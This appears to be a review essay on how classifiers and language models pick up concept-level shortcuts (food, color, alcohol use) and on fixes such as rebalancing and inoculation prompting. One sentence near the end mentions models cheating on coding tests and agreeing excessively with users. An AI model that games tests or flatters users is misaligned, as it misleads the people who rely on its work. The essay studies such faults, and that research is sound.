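The changed prompts are better evidence that models can pick up a rule from a few examples. Sentiment predicted only half of the labels in these prompts, and both models switched almost completely to labeling reviews by their source. Sixteen examples were enough for a rule based on broad subject matter, but not for one based on whether a review contained "food" or "nice", which the models followed only about a third of the time.

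This result suggests that a broad subject is easier to learn from a prompt than a single word. It doesn't show that the models used an abstract concept of film, because film reviews and Yelp reviews differ in style and in many words. The difference between the two sources is also much more obvious than the presence or absence of food in Yelp reviews.

Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 much more help in choosing the intended rule. Their prompt begins with an instruction to predict the sentiment of a review, and for two-label datasets the labels are the words "positive" and "negative". Si and colleagues didn't test an instruction to use sentiment, because their models already favored it, but they tested a similar instruction on MNLI. The labels in that test could stand for whether one sentence implies another or for the genre of the text, such as government reports or fiction. Text-Davinci-002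 followed implication for 66% of the test pairs without an instruction and 86% with one that described the task. For Davinci, the same instruction raised the figure only from 12% to 14%.

GPT-3.5 also follows instructions, and sentiment is an easy task for it, with about 98% accuracy on Yelp. These two facts can explain most of why the skew had so little effect. A better test of the conjecture would drop the instruction, replace the label words with 0 and 1, and compare prompts with, say, 4, 16 and 64 examples.

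A skewed prompt may do more harm when the intended task is difficult, as implication was for Davinci. Toxicity classification is a more practical case. When the labels could stand for either toxicity or the religion a comment mentions, Text-Davinci-002 followed religion 58% of the time, close enough to half that its choices might have been random. After Si and colleagues changed half of the examples to favour religion, it followed religion 78% of the time, but the same change in favour of toxicity made it follow toxicity only 57% of the time. The model picked up religion from the examples more readily than toxicity, which is what a moderator would want it to classify.

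*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tests much larger models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, on tasks where the answer is the name of a sport or a person. The models were consistently less accurate with ambiguous examples, which fit several rules, than with examples that fit only one. The gap generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. This gives the conjecture some support, since the choice of examples mattered less when there were fewer of them, but these tasks don't involve a skewed concept.

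### Bias that remains with balanced prompts

GPT-3.5 had a Bias@C of 9.46 for color and 11.58 for style even when the examples were balanced. These two concepts and music (6.40) account for most of the average. The other nine concepts average only 1.8 points in absolute value, which sampling error alone could produce.

Zhou and colleagues call the remaining bias an "inner spurious correlation" in the model. GPT-3.5 might have learned during pre-training that people who write about style tend to be pleased. The bias could also come from the test reviews, because words of praise such as "stylish" would raise Bias@C for any competent classifier.

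The results for style fit the second explanation better. Bias@C for style was between 11 and 18 points for all three models, whether or not the examples or training data were skewed. The models differ greatly in size and training, but they were all tested on the same reviews.

Color is a stronger candidate for an association learned in pre-training. DistilBERT, fine-tuned on the original shoe reviews, had a Bias@C of only 1.38 for color, so the test reviews don't produce a large value for every classifier. But DistilBERT had learned from 70,117 shoe reviews how buyers assign stars, while GPT-3.5 had eight examples and chose the right rating only about half the time. GPT-3.5 might give five stars only to very enthusiastic reviews, and happy buyers who mention color might tend to write more enthusiastically than other happy buyers. Its accuracy on five-star reviews would then be higher for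 those that mention color, even if it did not associate color with praise.

Adding neutral remarks about color to the test reviews would help separate these explanations. Running the model with no examples would also help, by showing how much of the bias exists without them. Zhou and colleagues did neither, but a later study of hospital records did something close to both.

### Alcohol, smoking and drug use in clinical notes

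In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on notes about patients' social history, the part of a medical record that covers matters such as work, housing and substance use. The models had to decide whether each note reported current drug use, past drug use or neither. The researchers then counted how often a model found drug use in notes that reported none.

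The table gives this false positive rate, as a percentage, for Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt examples included notes with and without drug use, and notes with different combinations of substances, so they were not meant to teach a link between alcohol and drugs.

| Prompt | Notes that report alcohol use | Other notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 66.2 | 28.8 | 37.4 |
| Three examples | 48.3 | 11.7 | 36.6 |
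| Up to eight examples | 45.5 | 10.8 | 34.7 |
| Warning against assumptions | 40.7 | 5.4 | 35.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33.8 | 6.8 | 27.0 |

Without examples, smoking gave a similar result, with false positive rates of 61.1% in notes that report smoking and 29.8% in the rest. Since no example could have caused these gaps, Sakib and colleagues attribute them to pre-training. Adding examples made the model more accurate on both kinds of note but left the gap for alcohol almost unchanged. With three examples, the gap was 16 percentage points for Qwen 72B and 51 for Med42 70B, a version of Llama 3 specialised for medicine, so medical training didn't remove the problem.

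The task is to report what the note records, and a patient's drinking is no evidence that the note records drug use. The shortcut is therefore clearly a mistake, even though people who drink may well be more likely to use drugs. The humour shortcut in film reviews is less clearly a mistake.

Sakib and colleagues tested whether the mention of alcohol itself causes the errors by deleting it from the notes and running Llama 3.1 70B again without examples. The false positive rate fell from 66.2% to 55.2%. The published percentages imply 145 such notes, so the deletion reduced errors from 96 to 80. The mention of alcohol therefore has some effect, but removing it closed less than a third of the 37-point gap.

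Other features of the notes must account for the rest. For example, notes that report drinking might also be more likely to report smoking, and a model could treat either as a sign of drug use. Among notes that report both, the false positive rate with three examples was 51.2%, slightly higher than the 48.3% for all notes that report alcohol use. Notes that report drinking may also be longer or describe drug use less directly. Zhou and colleagues measure concept bias by comparing groups, a method that would count the effects of all these differences as effects of alcohol.

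In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They then swapped the one word in the prompt that gave the patient's gender, leaving the summaries unchanged. They chose diseases for which they consider gender irrelevant to the diagnosis. The swap changed 9.7% to 53.5% of the answers, depending on the disease, and affected hypertension most.

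Because the rest of the input stays the same, differences between groups of notes can't explain these changes. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, since low-confidence answers may also change after an irrelevant edit. Counting how many answers change after swapping a word unrelated to the patient would show how much of the effect is specific to gender.

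## Whether models use the concept or only its words

The fine-tuning results on reviews are consistent with either a concept shortcut or a large collection of word shortcuts. After Zhou and colleagues deleted every negative Yelp review that mentions food, the concept of food perfectly predicted a positive review, but so did individual words such as "burger", "salsa" and "steak". The training set still had tens of thousands of reviews, so it probably contained most of the food words in the test reviews. A classifier that had learned a separate rule for each word could therefore have the same Bias@C as one that had learned a rule about food.

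### How a label could spread

A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. According to Zhou and colleagues, a model that learns to associate a label with one word also associates it with words that have similar vectors.

A simplified classifier shows how this could happen. Suppose that a word with vector h adds w·h to a review's score for "positive", where w is a vector of weights learned in training. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. A training step on a positive review containing "burger" adds a small multiple of burger's vector to the weights:

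w → w + η h(burger)

The score for "steak" then changes by η h(burger)·h(steak), even if "steak" never occurs in training. If the two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 unrelated directions), the score for "steak" rises 80% as much as the score for "burger". The score for "airport", with a similarity of 0.1, rises 10% as much. A real model also changes the word vectors during fine-tuning and adjusts them to the surrounding sentence, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

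No part of this classifier represents food in general. It applies the label to words similar to the training words, so the shortcut would extend beyond those words without following the boundaries of the concept. For example, it might barely affect an unusual dish but affect "kitchen" or "grocery". Training examples can also prevent this extension, because negative reviews containing "steak" would lower that word's score.

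### Shoe-review words in DistilBERT

To look for such groups of similar vectors, Zhou and colleagues first needed words for each concept. They ranked the words in the shoe reviews by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word t and a concept c occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(t, c) = log[P(t, c) / (P(t)P(c))]

Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 reviews mention size. The counts below are invented, and the logarithm is natural.

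| Word | Reviews with the word | Expected to mention size | Actually mention size | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 500 | 200 | 400 | log 2 = 0.69 |
| 9m | 5 | 2 | 5 | log 2.5 = 0.92 |

"9m" ranks above "small", although "small" occurs in a hundred times as many reviews. Any word that occurs only in reviews about size gets the highest possible PMI, even if it occurs just once. This probably explains why the top ten for size includes "9m", "8w", "c/d" and "7-75". Neither "size" nor "style" is in the top ten for its own concept.

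Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on the shoe reviews, ran these words through it, and took each word's vector from the last layer. They left out words with special characters, such as "c/d", so at most 27 of the 30 remained. They grouped the words using hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar words first and then the most similar groups. They report four small clusters, "each representing a concept", although there were only three concepts.

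The clusters could have simpler causes. Color names probably have similar vectors in any language model, and "9m", "95" and "105" are made of similar characters. Chew and colleagues found that in RoBERTa before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "spielberg" included "spiel", "spiegel" and "iceberg", so closeness can reflect spelling. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare their clusters with those in DistilBERT before fine-tuning, and they didn't include words unrelated to the three concepts.

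Even if the clusters reflect meaning, they show only that a label could spread, not that it did. After training on the original shoe reviews, DistilBERT's Bias@C was just 1.38 for color and 2.11 for size. The clustering probably used the same model. If so, color and size words formed clusters in a classifier that hardly used either concept as a shortcut.

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, explain why it is hard to find a concept inside a model when the concept is correlated with particular words. In their example, a language has only two verb forms: "goes", which is always singular and makes up 70% of verbs, and "walk", which is always plural and makes up 30%. Knowing the verb therefore reveals its grammatical number, which provides 0.88 bits of information. A researcher could remove the part of the vector that encodes number and still recover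 the number from the part that encodes the verb. Similarly, a review that contains "burger" almost always mentions food.

To avoid this problem, Guerner and colleagues combined the presumed concept part of one text's vector with the remaining part of another's. They tested the method in GPT-2 and Llama 2 on grammatical number, grammatical gender, and opinions about food, service, noise and ambiance in the CeBaB restaurant reviews. On average, removing the concept part eliminated 64% of the information about the concept, while the concept part alone kept 50%. The models therefore encode these concepts only partly separately from other information. In the restaurant reviews, the food concept was whether the food was good or bad, so the results don't show whether the models encode a mere mention of food in the same way.

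### Words that move towards a label

Chew and colleagues found that fine-tuning on data with single-word shortcuts can make a model represent unrelated words similarly. They filtered a sample of Amazon reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards, they included "flawed" and "disappointing", while those of "book" included "perfect" and "remarkable".

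To measure this change, they listed a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. A reference model, trained on unskewed reviews, estimated how positive each neighbour was. The word's "spurious score" is the average absolute difference between the two lists' estimates, compared rank by rank. For "movie" it was 67.4 after training on skewed reviews and 0.09 after training on unskewed ones.

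For "film" it was 0.03 in both cases, although "film" was the nearest neighbour of "movie" before fine-tuning. The negative label evidently did not spread from "movie" to "film". This does not necessarily count against Zhou and colleagues' explanation, because the filter removed only positive reviews containing "movie". Positive reviews that say "film" and not "movie" stayed in the training data and would have counteracted any spread. The result shows that a model can treat two similar words differently when the training data support the difference, but not what happens to a word that is missing from the training data.

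The single-word shortcuts were very strong. RoBERTa trained on skewed reviews was 53.3% accurate on unskewed reviews containing "book" or "movie", compared with 95.6% for a model trained on unskewed reviews. DistilBERT trained on Yelp data with no negative food reviews was still 97.6% accurate on reviews that mention food. This is a loose comparison because the models and datasets differ, but it suggests that one repeated word is much easier to learn as a shortcut than a concept expressed in many ways. In Si and colleagues' prompting experiments, GPT-3 models picked up the source of a review more readily than a word, but those sources differed in far more than one concept.

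The lists of neighbours are partly another way of describing the classifier's predictions. Chew and colleagues entered each word as a separate text and averaged the last layer's output, which is close to what the classifier uses to choose a label. A classifier that has learned to predict "negative" whenever "movie" appears is likely to give the word a vector similar to the one for "disappointing". The movement may therefore be a result of the shortcut rather than its cause.

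Naturally occurring skews have the same effect. In a set of online comments, the neighbours of "Canada" included "Spain", "Australia" and "Italy" before fine-tuning on toxicity labels, and were mostly insults afterwards. Chew and colleagues list eight confirmed spurious words for these comments. "Canada" is the only country among them, so there is no sign that the label spread strongly from Canada to countries in general. The list also includes "witches" and "pitches", each one letter away from a common insult, so a label may spread through spelling as well as meaning.

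Zhou and colleagues describe words grouped by concept, and Chew and colleagues describe words grouped by label. Both could be right if similarity of meaning helps a label spread early in fine-tuning and the affected words then move towards the words that express that label. One test, which neither study ran, would be to remove some dishes from the training reviews entirely, skew the rest, and check whether the names of the missing dishes also move towards words of praise.

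### Hiding ten words

Zhou and colleagues tested the word explanation more directly. Before fine-tuning, they replaced the ten words with the highest PMI for a concept with a marker for a hidden word. If those words caused the bias, it should disappear. They did this for concepts whose Bias@C had exceeded one point in either direction after training on the original data. The table gives the mean absolute Bias@C over these concepts, mostly calculated from the published values. For the last row, they balanced the labels for each concept by adding reviews written by GPT-3.5.

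| Training data | DistilBERT, 8 concepts | LLaMA 2, 10 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.90 | 4.19 |
| Ten words hidden | 4.41 | 2.98 |
| Rebalanced | 2.74 | 2.90 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the shortcut "is not equivalent to the shortcut on a few tokens". DistilBERT's results are consistent with that, since hiding the words reduced its average by 0.5 points, less than a quarter of the reduction from rebalancing. For LLaMA 2, however, hiding ten words produced over 90% of the reduction from rebalancing.

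The bias that remains in LLaMA 2 after masking is weak evidence of a concept shortcut, because rebalancing, which removes the skew for the whole concept, left nearly the same amount. Much of this bias may be unrelated to the training skew. The style concept in the shoe reviews accounts for 45% of the total after masking, and its Bias@C was still 11.4 after rebalancing. Words of praise such as "stylish" can raise that score without any shortcut.

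DistilBERT's average reduction was small, but the results differed widely between concepts. Bias@C fell for six of the eight but rose from 1.38 to 5.94 for color and from 3.70 to 4.75 for acting. Without color, the average would have fallen from 5.4 to 4.2. There is no obvious reason why deleting color words would strengthen a color shortcut, so the increase may come from chance differences between training runs, which could also explain some of the reductions. Because Zhou and colleagues chose concepts with a larger measured bias, the average would probably fall somewhat even if they retrained the model on the same data. They could have measured that fall by retraining on unaltered reviews.

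The choice of which words to hide is a bigger problem. PMI favours rare words, and hiding a rare word changes few reviews. For size, the researchers hid "9m" and "7-75" but left "size" in place, and for style they left "style". The test could therefore have almost no effect on a shortcut based on a few common words. Hiding the words that most affect the classifier's predictions would be a stronger test, especially if the number of hidden words rose in steps from ten to several hundred.

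The marker may also have distorted the results. In the altered training data, it occurs only where one of the ten words used to be, so it signals the concept and occurs more often than any word it replaced. A classifier could therefore learn a shortcut from the marker to the label. If the test reviews were unaltered, they would not contain the marker, so the measured bias would fall even though the classifier had only replaced one shortcut with another.

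Zhou and colleagues also masked words only in the original data, where most concepts had little bias to explain. Masking words in the filtered data too would have shown whether a few words caused the much larger bias values there, such as DistilBERT's 14.94 for food in CeBaB.

Testing with words absent from training avoids most of these problems. In the benchmark of inserted shortcuts, BERT's accuracy still fell when the place names were unseen, although the names always appeared in the same sentence.

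### Editing one aspect of a review

A researcher can also change the concept in a text and see how the prediction changes. For restaurant reviews, this can be done with the CeBaB pairs, which crowdworkers wrote for Abraham and colleagues. The average change over many pairs estimates the concept's causal effect on the predictions. The crowdworkers could change any words that expressed the opinion, so the edits aren't limited to a list of words.

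Abraham and colleagues' figures for edits about food allow a rough test for a food shortcut. Removing praise cost a review 1.02 stars from people and 0.82 from BERT, and removing complaints gained it 1.37 and 1.00. Suppose that BERT responds to an opinion about food a fraction k as strongly as people do, and also adds s stars whenever a review mentions food at all. Removing praise then costs the review both amounts, while removing a complaint gains the first and loses the second:

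1.02k + s = 0.82

1.37k − s = 1.00

The solution is k ≈ 0.76 and s ≈ 0.04. On this calculation, a bare mention of food adds only about 0.04 stars to BERT's prediction. This agrees with the small Bias@C for food that Zhou and colleagues found in DistilBERT on the original CeBaB data.

The estimate assumes that BERT responds to praise and complaints with the same k, since a weaker response to complaints alone would look like a positive s. It also assumes that the edit removes the mention of food along with the opinion. If "we had dinner there" remains after the edit, both versions mention food, and the comparison would miss part of the shortcut.

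The same pairs could help explain DistilBERT's large Bias@C after training on the filtered CeBaB data. If the model had learned that mentions of food predict a high rating, removing praise for the food would lower its predictions more than usual, because the edit would also remove the mention of food, which raises the prediction by itself. If the model had only failed to learn how people complain about food, removing praise would have its normal effect and removing complaints would have little effect. Zhou and colleagues used CeBaB's reviews but not its pairs, so they could not distinguish these explanations.

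### Patterns in the data and patterns in the model

Ravuru and Srivastava also use edits in UNMASK, but they start with surface patterns that a program can detect. They showed GPT-4o batches of training examples without labels and asked for patterns that recur but aren't needed for the task. Each proposal came with a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. For natural language inference, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after removing duplicates and patterns with faulty code.

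They then tested which patterns were associated with a label, correcting for the number of tests, and kept those whose association also appeared in held-out data. From these, they selected ten by strength of association, frequency and how well each predicted its label. GPT-4o then edited each pattern out of example texts. The Python code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the new text without seeing the intended answer. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

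Ravuru and Srivastava consider a pattern to be used by the classifier if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. The table shows five of the ten patterns and the size of the drop for each in BERT.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Drop (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
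| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | yes | yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | no | no |

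The last pattern has the highest odds ratio of the ten, yet it did not pass the test for reliance in either model. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as proof that a strong correlation in the data need not make a model rely on it. But the test had only 27 pairs of texts for this pattern, and BERT's average drop was larger than for two patterns that passed. By their estimate, the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. RoBERTa's result for the fourth pattern is better evidence for their point, because the model's predictions hardly changed over 78 pairs.

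On CivilComments, both models used all ten selected patterns. Six are lists of words for religious, racial or sexual groups, and removing them lowered the predicted probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points in one BERT run. These figures may overstate the effect of each pattern because the edit removed all the patterns in a comment together, so a comment could lose an insult along with the name of a religion. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, BERT still used nine of the ten.

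The largest drop, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, so the procedure doesn't reliably separate spurious patterns from genuine ones. It shows that a classifier relies on certain words, but a person still has to decide whether the classifier should rely on them.

The sentiment patterns came from short film-review excerpts (SST-2) and full reviews (IMDB). All ten IMDB patterns were lists of opinion words, such as "superb" and "excellent", and the SST-2 patterns were similar. There were enough examples to test five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and BERT did not pass the test for any of them. Removing a pattern changed the probability of its label by an average of 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because opinion words express the sentiment the classifier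 is supposed to detect. However, the same reasoning would apply to insults in toxic comments, where removal had a very large effect.

The nature of the edits is a better explanation. They had to preserve the sentiment, so a scathing review remained scathing without the word "terrible". The IMDB reviews also average 231 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves plenty of other evidence. A classifier that reads sentiment well should give nearly the same answer before and after such an edit. The result shows that BERT, in a single training run, didn't depend on these particular lists.

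The IMDB results are not evidence for or against concept shortcuts, because none of the selected patterns concerned acting, music or any other subject of a film review. The selection was also unlikely to pick up a mild link between a subject and sentiment. If 60% of reviews that mention music were positive, compared with 48% of the rest, the odds ratio would be (0.60/0.40)/(0.48/0.52), or about 1.6. That is just above the required minimum of 1.5, but the ten patterns selected on IMDB all have odds ratios above 4.

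However, a word list can approximate a subject, as the lists of religious terms do. To test for a food shortcut, a researcher could write a list of food terms and edit each review in two ways, keeping the reviewer's overall opinion the same. The first edit would replace the listed words with descriptions of the same meal, and the second would remove the meal altogether. A classifier that relies on the words should change its prediction after the first edit, while one that relies on the concept should change it only after the second.

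## Countering the shortcut through training data and prompts

Edited reviews can be used to train a classifier as well as to test one. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write such reviews to balance the labels of a concept, and compared this with deleting some of the existing reviews. Wichers and colleagues kept a skewed dataset but changed the instruction that came with each review.

### Two ways to rebalance

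In the invented dataset of 10,000 reviews, 2,400 positive and 1,600 negative reviews mention food. *Downsampling* deletes 800 of the positive food reviews, which leaves 1,600 of each kind. *Upsampling* keeps every review and adds 800 new negative ones that mention food.

To produce the new reviews, Zhou and colleagues took negative reviews that didn't mention food and asked GPT-3.5 to add mentions of food without changing the sentiment. The prompt included five texts with the concept and five without it. One reviewer was "fairly disappointed" with a zoo, where the signs were unclear and many exhibits were on loan. GPT-3.5 kept this text unchanged and added a sentence: "The food options consisted of a small cafe with limited choices."

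The original zoo review also stays in the training set, so the classifier trains on two nearly identical texts with the same label, only one of which mentions food. Within such a pair, food doesn't help predict the label. Downsampling creates no such pairs and only weakens the overall link between food and the label.

Neither method removes the link completely, because both balance the labels only among reviews with the concept and leave the other reviews unchanged. In the example, 50% of food reviews are positive after rebalancing, compared with 43% of reviews that don't mention food. The odds of a positive label are still 1.3 times as high when a review mentions food, down from about 2. Removing the link would require the same share of positive reviews in both groups.

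### How much the bias fell

Zhou and colleagues applied both methods to the original datasets, using the same concepts as in their test of hiding ten words. The table gives Bias@C in percentage points. The averages in the last row ignore the sign.

| Concept | DistilBERT, original | Down-sampled | Up-sampled | LLaMA 2, original | Down-sampled | Up-sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: size | 2.11 | 2.25 | 1.20 | −1.46 | 2.88 | −0.62 |
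| Shoes: color | 1.38 | 2.54 | 2.06 | 3.87 | 4.10 | −2.01 |
| Shoes: style | 11.56 | 9.79 | 9.16 | 16.01 | 11.62 | 11.37 |
| IMDB: acting | 3.70 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 3.51 | 2.28 | 1.91 |
| IMDB: comedy | 2.51 | −0.37 | −0.32 | 1.23 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| IMDB: music | 12.07 | 7.71 | 4.05 | 5.35 | 8.56 | 8.01 |
| Yelp: food | 3.42 | −0.88 | 2.86 | 2.62 | 4.39 | 1.83 |
| Yelp: service | 2.44 | 1.57 | 0.39 | 1.41 | −0.35 | 0.41 |
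| CeBaB: food | | | | 3.04 | 2.16 | 1.83 |
| CeBaB: service | | | | −3.44 | −1.86 | 0.21 |
| Mean absolute value | 4.90 | 3.39 | 2.74 | 4.19 | 3.91 | 2.90 |

(For DistilBERT with downsampling, Zhou and colleagues give an average of 3.43 in their text, slightly more than their own values produce.)

Upsampling reduced the size of the bias for seven of DistilBERT's eight concepts and nine of LLaMA 2's ten. As with hiding ten words, some of the decline is probably because the concepts were chosen for their high measured bias. Downsampling helped LLaMA 2 much less, reducing the bias for six concepts and increasing it for four. Excluding the style concept, the average rose slightly, from 2.9 to 3.1 points.

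Music accounts for nearly half of upsampling's total effect on DistilBERT, but its starting Bias@C of 12.07 looks too high. Bias@C for music also fell to about 8 after downsampling, after hiding ten words, and even after the filtering that should have raised it. If the true starting value was nearer 8, upsampling lowered the bias for music by about 4 points rather than 8. For LLaMA 2, upsampling raised the bias for music from 5.35 to 8.01. Probably few negative film reviews mention music, so Bias@C for this concept depends on a few test texts and can vary a lot between training runs.

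The results for BoolQ are worse. Downsampling moved DistilBERT's Bias@C for history from 5.21 to −8.95 and for country from −1.22 to 4.84. Upsampling brought history to −0.85 but doubled the size of the country bias. With LLaMA 2, upsampling moved history from 0.82 to −3.23 and left most of the large country bias in place. DistilBERT had barely learned this task, so its results reflect unstable training more than the effect of rebalancing.

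Zhou and colleagues developed upsampling partly because they expected downsampling to reduce accuracy by discarding data. With upsampling, DistilBERT's average accuracy on reviews with the concept (Acc@C) rose from 79.24% to 80.38%, while its accuracy on other reviews stayed at about 79%. With downsampling, Acc@C fell for four of the eight concepts and rose for the other four, and the average, calculated from the published values, rose slightly to 79.43%. Zhou and colleagues still conclude that downsampling harms accuracy, citing the four declines.

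The LLaMA 2 results are better evidence that rebalancing can reduce accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues downsampled CeBaB for food, the model's accuracy fell by 4.5 points on reviews with food and 5.2 points on the rest. Lost data may explain part of the drop, since CeBaB is small and evening out its five ratings can discard many texts. But upsampling also lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on reviews without food, so lost data can't be the whole explanation.

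A harder test would have used the filtered datasets, where DistilBERT's bias was much larger. Downsampling can't repair those datasets, because if no negative food reviews exist, the only way to balance the labels by deletion is to delete all the food reviews. Upsampling could supply the missing negative reviews and would be most useful there, but Zhou and colleagues tried it only on the original data.

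### What generated reviews may add

The more skewed a concept's labels are, the more upsampling relies on generated text. In the example above, GPT-3.5 would write a third of the negative food reviews. If 90% of the 4,000 food reviews had instead been positive, upsampling would add 3,200 generated negative reviews to the 400 real ones, so 89% of the negative reviews would be generated.

With two labels, every generated review for a concept also has the same label. GPT-3.5's sentence about the zoo's cafe reads more like a brochure than a diner's complaint. If many of its additions sound like this, a classifier could learn that food described this way is a negative sign and still treat food described in a customer's own words as a positive one. The original shortcut would then survive on real reviews. The test reviews came from customers, so the drop in Bias@C suggests that this didn't happen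 on a large scale, but a smaller effect may explain why the drop wasn't larger. The classifier could also misjudge real reviews written with a language model's help. Zhou and colleagues didn't test for either problem. They could have had GPT-3.5 add the concept to equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so that its style would not predict the label.

The added sentence is also a mild complaint, since it describes a small cafe with limited choices. It therefore gives the classifier an example of how people criticise food, as well as a mention of food in a negative review. A lower Bias@C after upsampling could mean that the classifier has stopped treating food as a positive sign or that it has become better at recognising complaints about food. Adding a neutral sentence instead, such as "we had lunch at the cafe with our family", would separate the two explanations.

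It is also unclear how often GPT-3.5 preserved the sentiment as instructed, because Zhou and colleagues present the zoo review as a case study and report no check of the other generated texts. Keeping a shoe review at exactly two stars is harder than keeping a zoo review negative. In BoolQ, GPT-3.5 had to insert a country or some history without changing the correct answer to the question.

Both methods also require someone to name the concept in advance and identify which training texts contain it. Zhou and colleagues found their concepts by asking GPT-3.5 which ones came up most often, so they would have missed a rarer concept with a stronger skew. They built a separate training set for each concept. Most real reviews mention several concepts, so deleting positive food reviews also changes the balance for service and price. A practitioner would want one classifier without any of these biases,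 but Zhou and colleagues don't report how balancing one concept affects the others.

### Asking for the bias during training

*Inoculation prompting* also requires the developer to name the concept, but it needs no new reviews or deletions. During fine-tuning, the developer adds to every prompt an instruction that openly describes or requests the unwanted behaviour, then omits it when using the model. Wichers and colleagues tested this on several faults, including cheating on coding tests and excessive agreement with users. One of their four main experiments concerned a concept shortcut.

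For that experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the skewed CeBaB data described earlier, in which ambiance always goes with high ratings, using instructions such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." They then tested the model without the instruction on reviews with the link reversed, and averaged accuracy over the labels and over at least ten training runs.

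The inoculated model was much more accurate on this test than a model trained on the same data without the instruction. Wichers and colleagues plot the accuracies without giving exact values, but they report that the best of six instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on skewed rather than unskewed data. The inoculated model also did much better than the original Llama 3, though some of that gain must come from learning how CeBaB's ratings work.

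The instruction worked better when it told the model that ambiance reviews have higher ratings than when it told the model to give them higher ratings. Calling ambiance a "category" also worked better than referring to reviews "about ambiance". Stating the exact ratings for each group worked slightly worse than just saying that ambiance reviews had higher ones.

Wichers and colleagues tested whether any unusual instruction would help, just by making the training prompts different from the test prompts. They used the same sentence with food or shoe size in place of ambiance. These versions protected the model much less, so the instruction's content must matter.

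Corrective instructions at test time also did little to counter the shortcut. Wichers and colleagues trained a model normally and then told it during the test that reviews can have any rating "regardless of category", which made only a small difference. Sakib and colleagues found that a warning against assumptions barely changed the gap between clinical notes with and without alcohol use.

A weakness of the reversed test is that a model can score well on it by linking ambiance with low ratings, as well as by not linking ambiance with high ones. There is no sign of a large overcorrection, since even the best instruction left accuracy below that of the model trained on unskewed data. Also reporting accuracy on reviews with the original link, as Zhou, Tang and colleagues did for their inserted shortcuts, would show whether the model had overcorrected.

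### Tags and the food experiment

The ambiance prompts listed each review's concepts by name, so the model may have relied on the word "ambiance" in that list. This is more likely because Wichers and colleagues added the lists to make the shortcut easier to learn, and the instructions that worked best referred to them.

The food version is the better test because its prompts had no tags. The training instructions stated that reviews mentioning food have a score of 3 or 4, the top two ratings. On reversed data, inoculation again did significantly better than the alternatives, including normal training and a corrective instruction at test time. For the instruction to help, the model had to connect the word "food" with reviews that may mention only a steak or a dessert, which a model of this size can evidently do when an instruction names the concept.

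This doesn't show whether the model trained without the instruction had learned a concept or a collection of words. Even if it had learned separate rules for "steak", "dessert" and a hundred other words, an instruction about food could have prevented it from learning them. A model that already predicts high ratings for food reviews makes smaller errors on them during training, so training does less to teach it rules about individual dishes.

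### Why asking for a bias may prevent it

Wichers and colleagues give essentially this explanation. Training changes a model in proportion to its errors. If the instruction already makes the model rate ambiance reviews highly, its predictions match the skewed labels, so training does little to make the habit permanent.

They also sketch the idea as a formula. Let S be the strength of the shortcut, for example the accuracy on reviews with the training link minus the accuracy on reversed reviews. Then

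S(after) = S(before) + k × [S(data) − S(instruction)]

S(before) and S(after) are the strengths without the instruction, before and after training. S(data) is the strength that the training data reward, and S(instruction) is the strength that the instruction produces in the untrained model. The factor k measures how much of what the model learns with the instruction carries over to prompts without it.

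As a hypothetical example, suppose S(before) is 5 points, S(data) is 60 and k is 1. If an instruction about ambiance produces a shortcut of 50 points, training adds only the remaining 10, and the model ends up at 15. An instruction about shoe size doesn't affect how the model treats ambiance, so S(instruction) is 5, training adds 55 points, and the model ends up at 60, the same as without any instruction.

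The formula predicts that instructions that produce a stronger bias before training will protect better against it. To test this, Wichers and colleagues measured how strong the shortcut was when the original model was given each instruction, then compared this with accuracy on the reversed test after training with that instruction. The correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for the other faults. A developer could therefore test many instructions without training on each, then train only with the one that produces the most bias.

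The correlation of 0.90 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison covers only a few instructions and includes neutral ones and ones about the wrong concept. Those instructions produce little bias and give little protection, while the six about ambiance produce more bias and give more protection. This difference between the groups could create a high correlation even if the measure didn't help a developer choose among the six, which is what they would need it for.

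Another experiment suggests that such an instruction may also stop a model from learning a trait the instruction doesn't mention. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, on answers that were both playful and brief, with an instruction asking for brevity. As intended, the model became playful but not brief. But when the answers were empathetic and playful and the instruction asked for playfulness, the model learned neither trait. The researchers suggest that playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway, so the instruction accounted for both traits.

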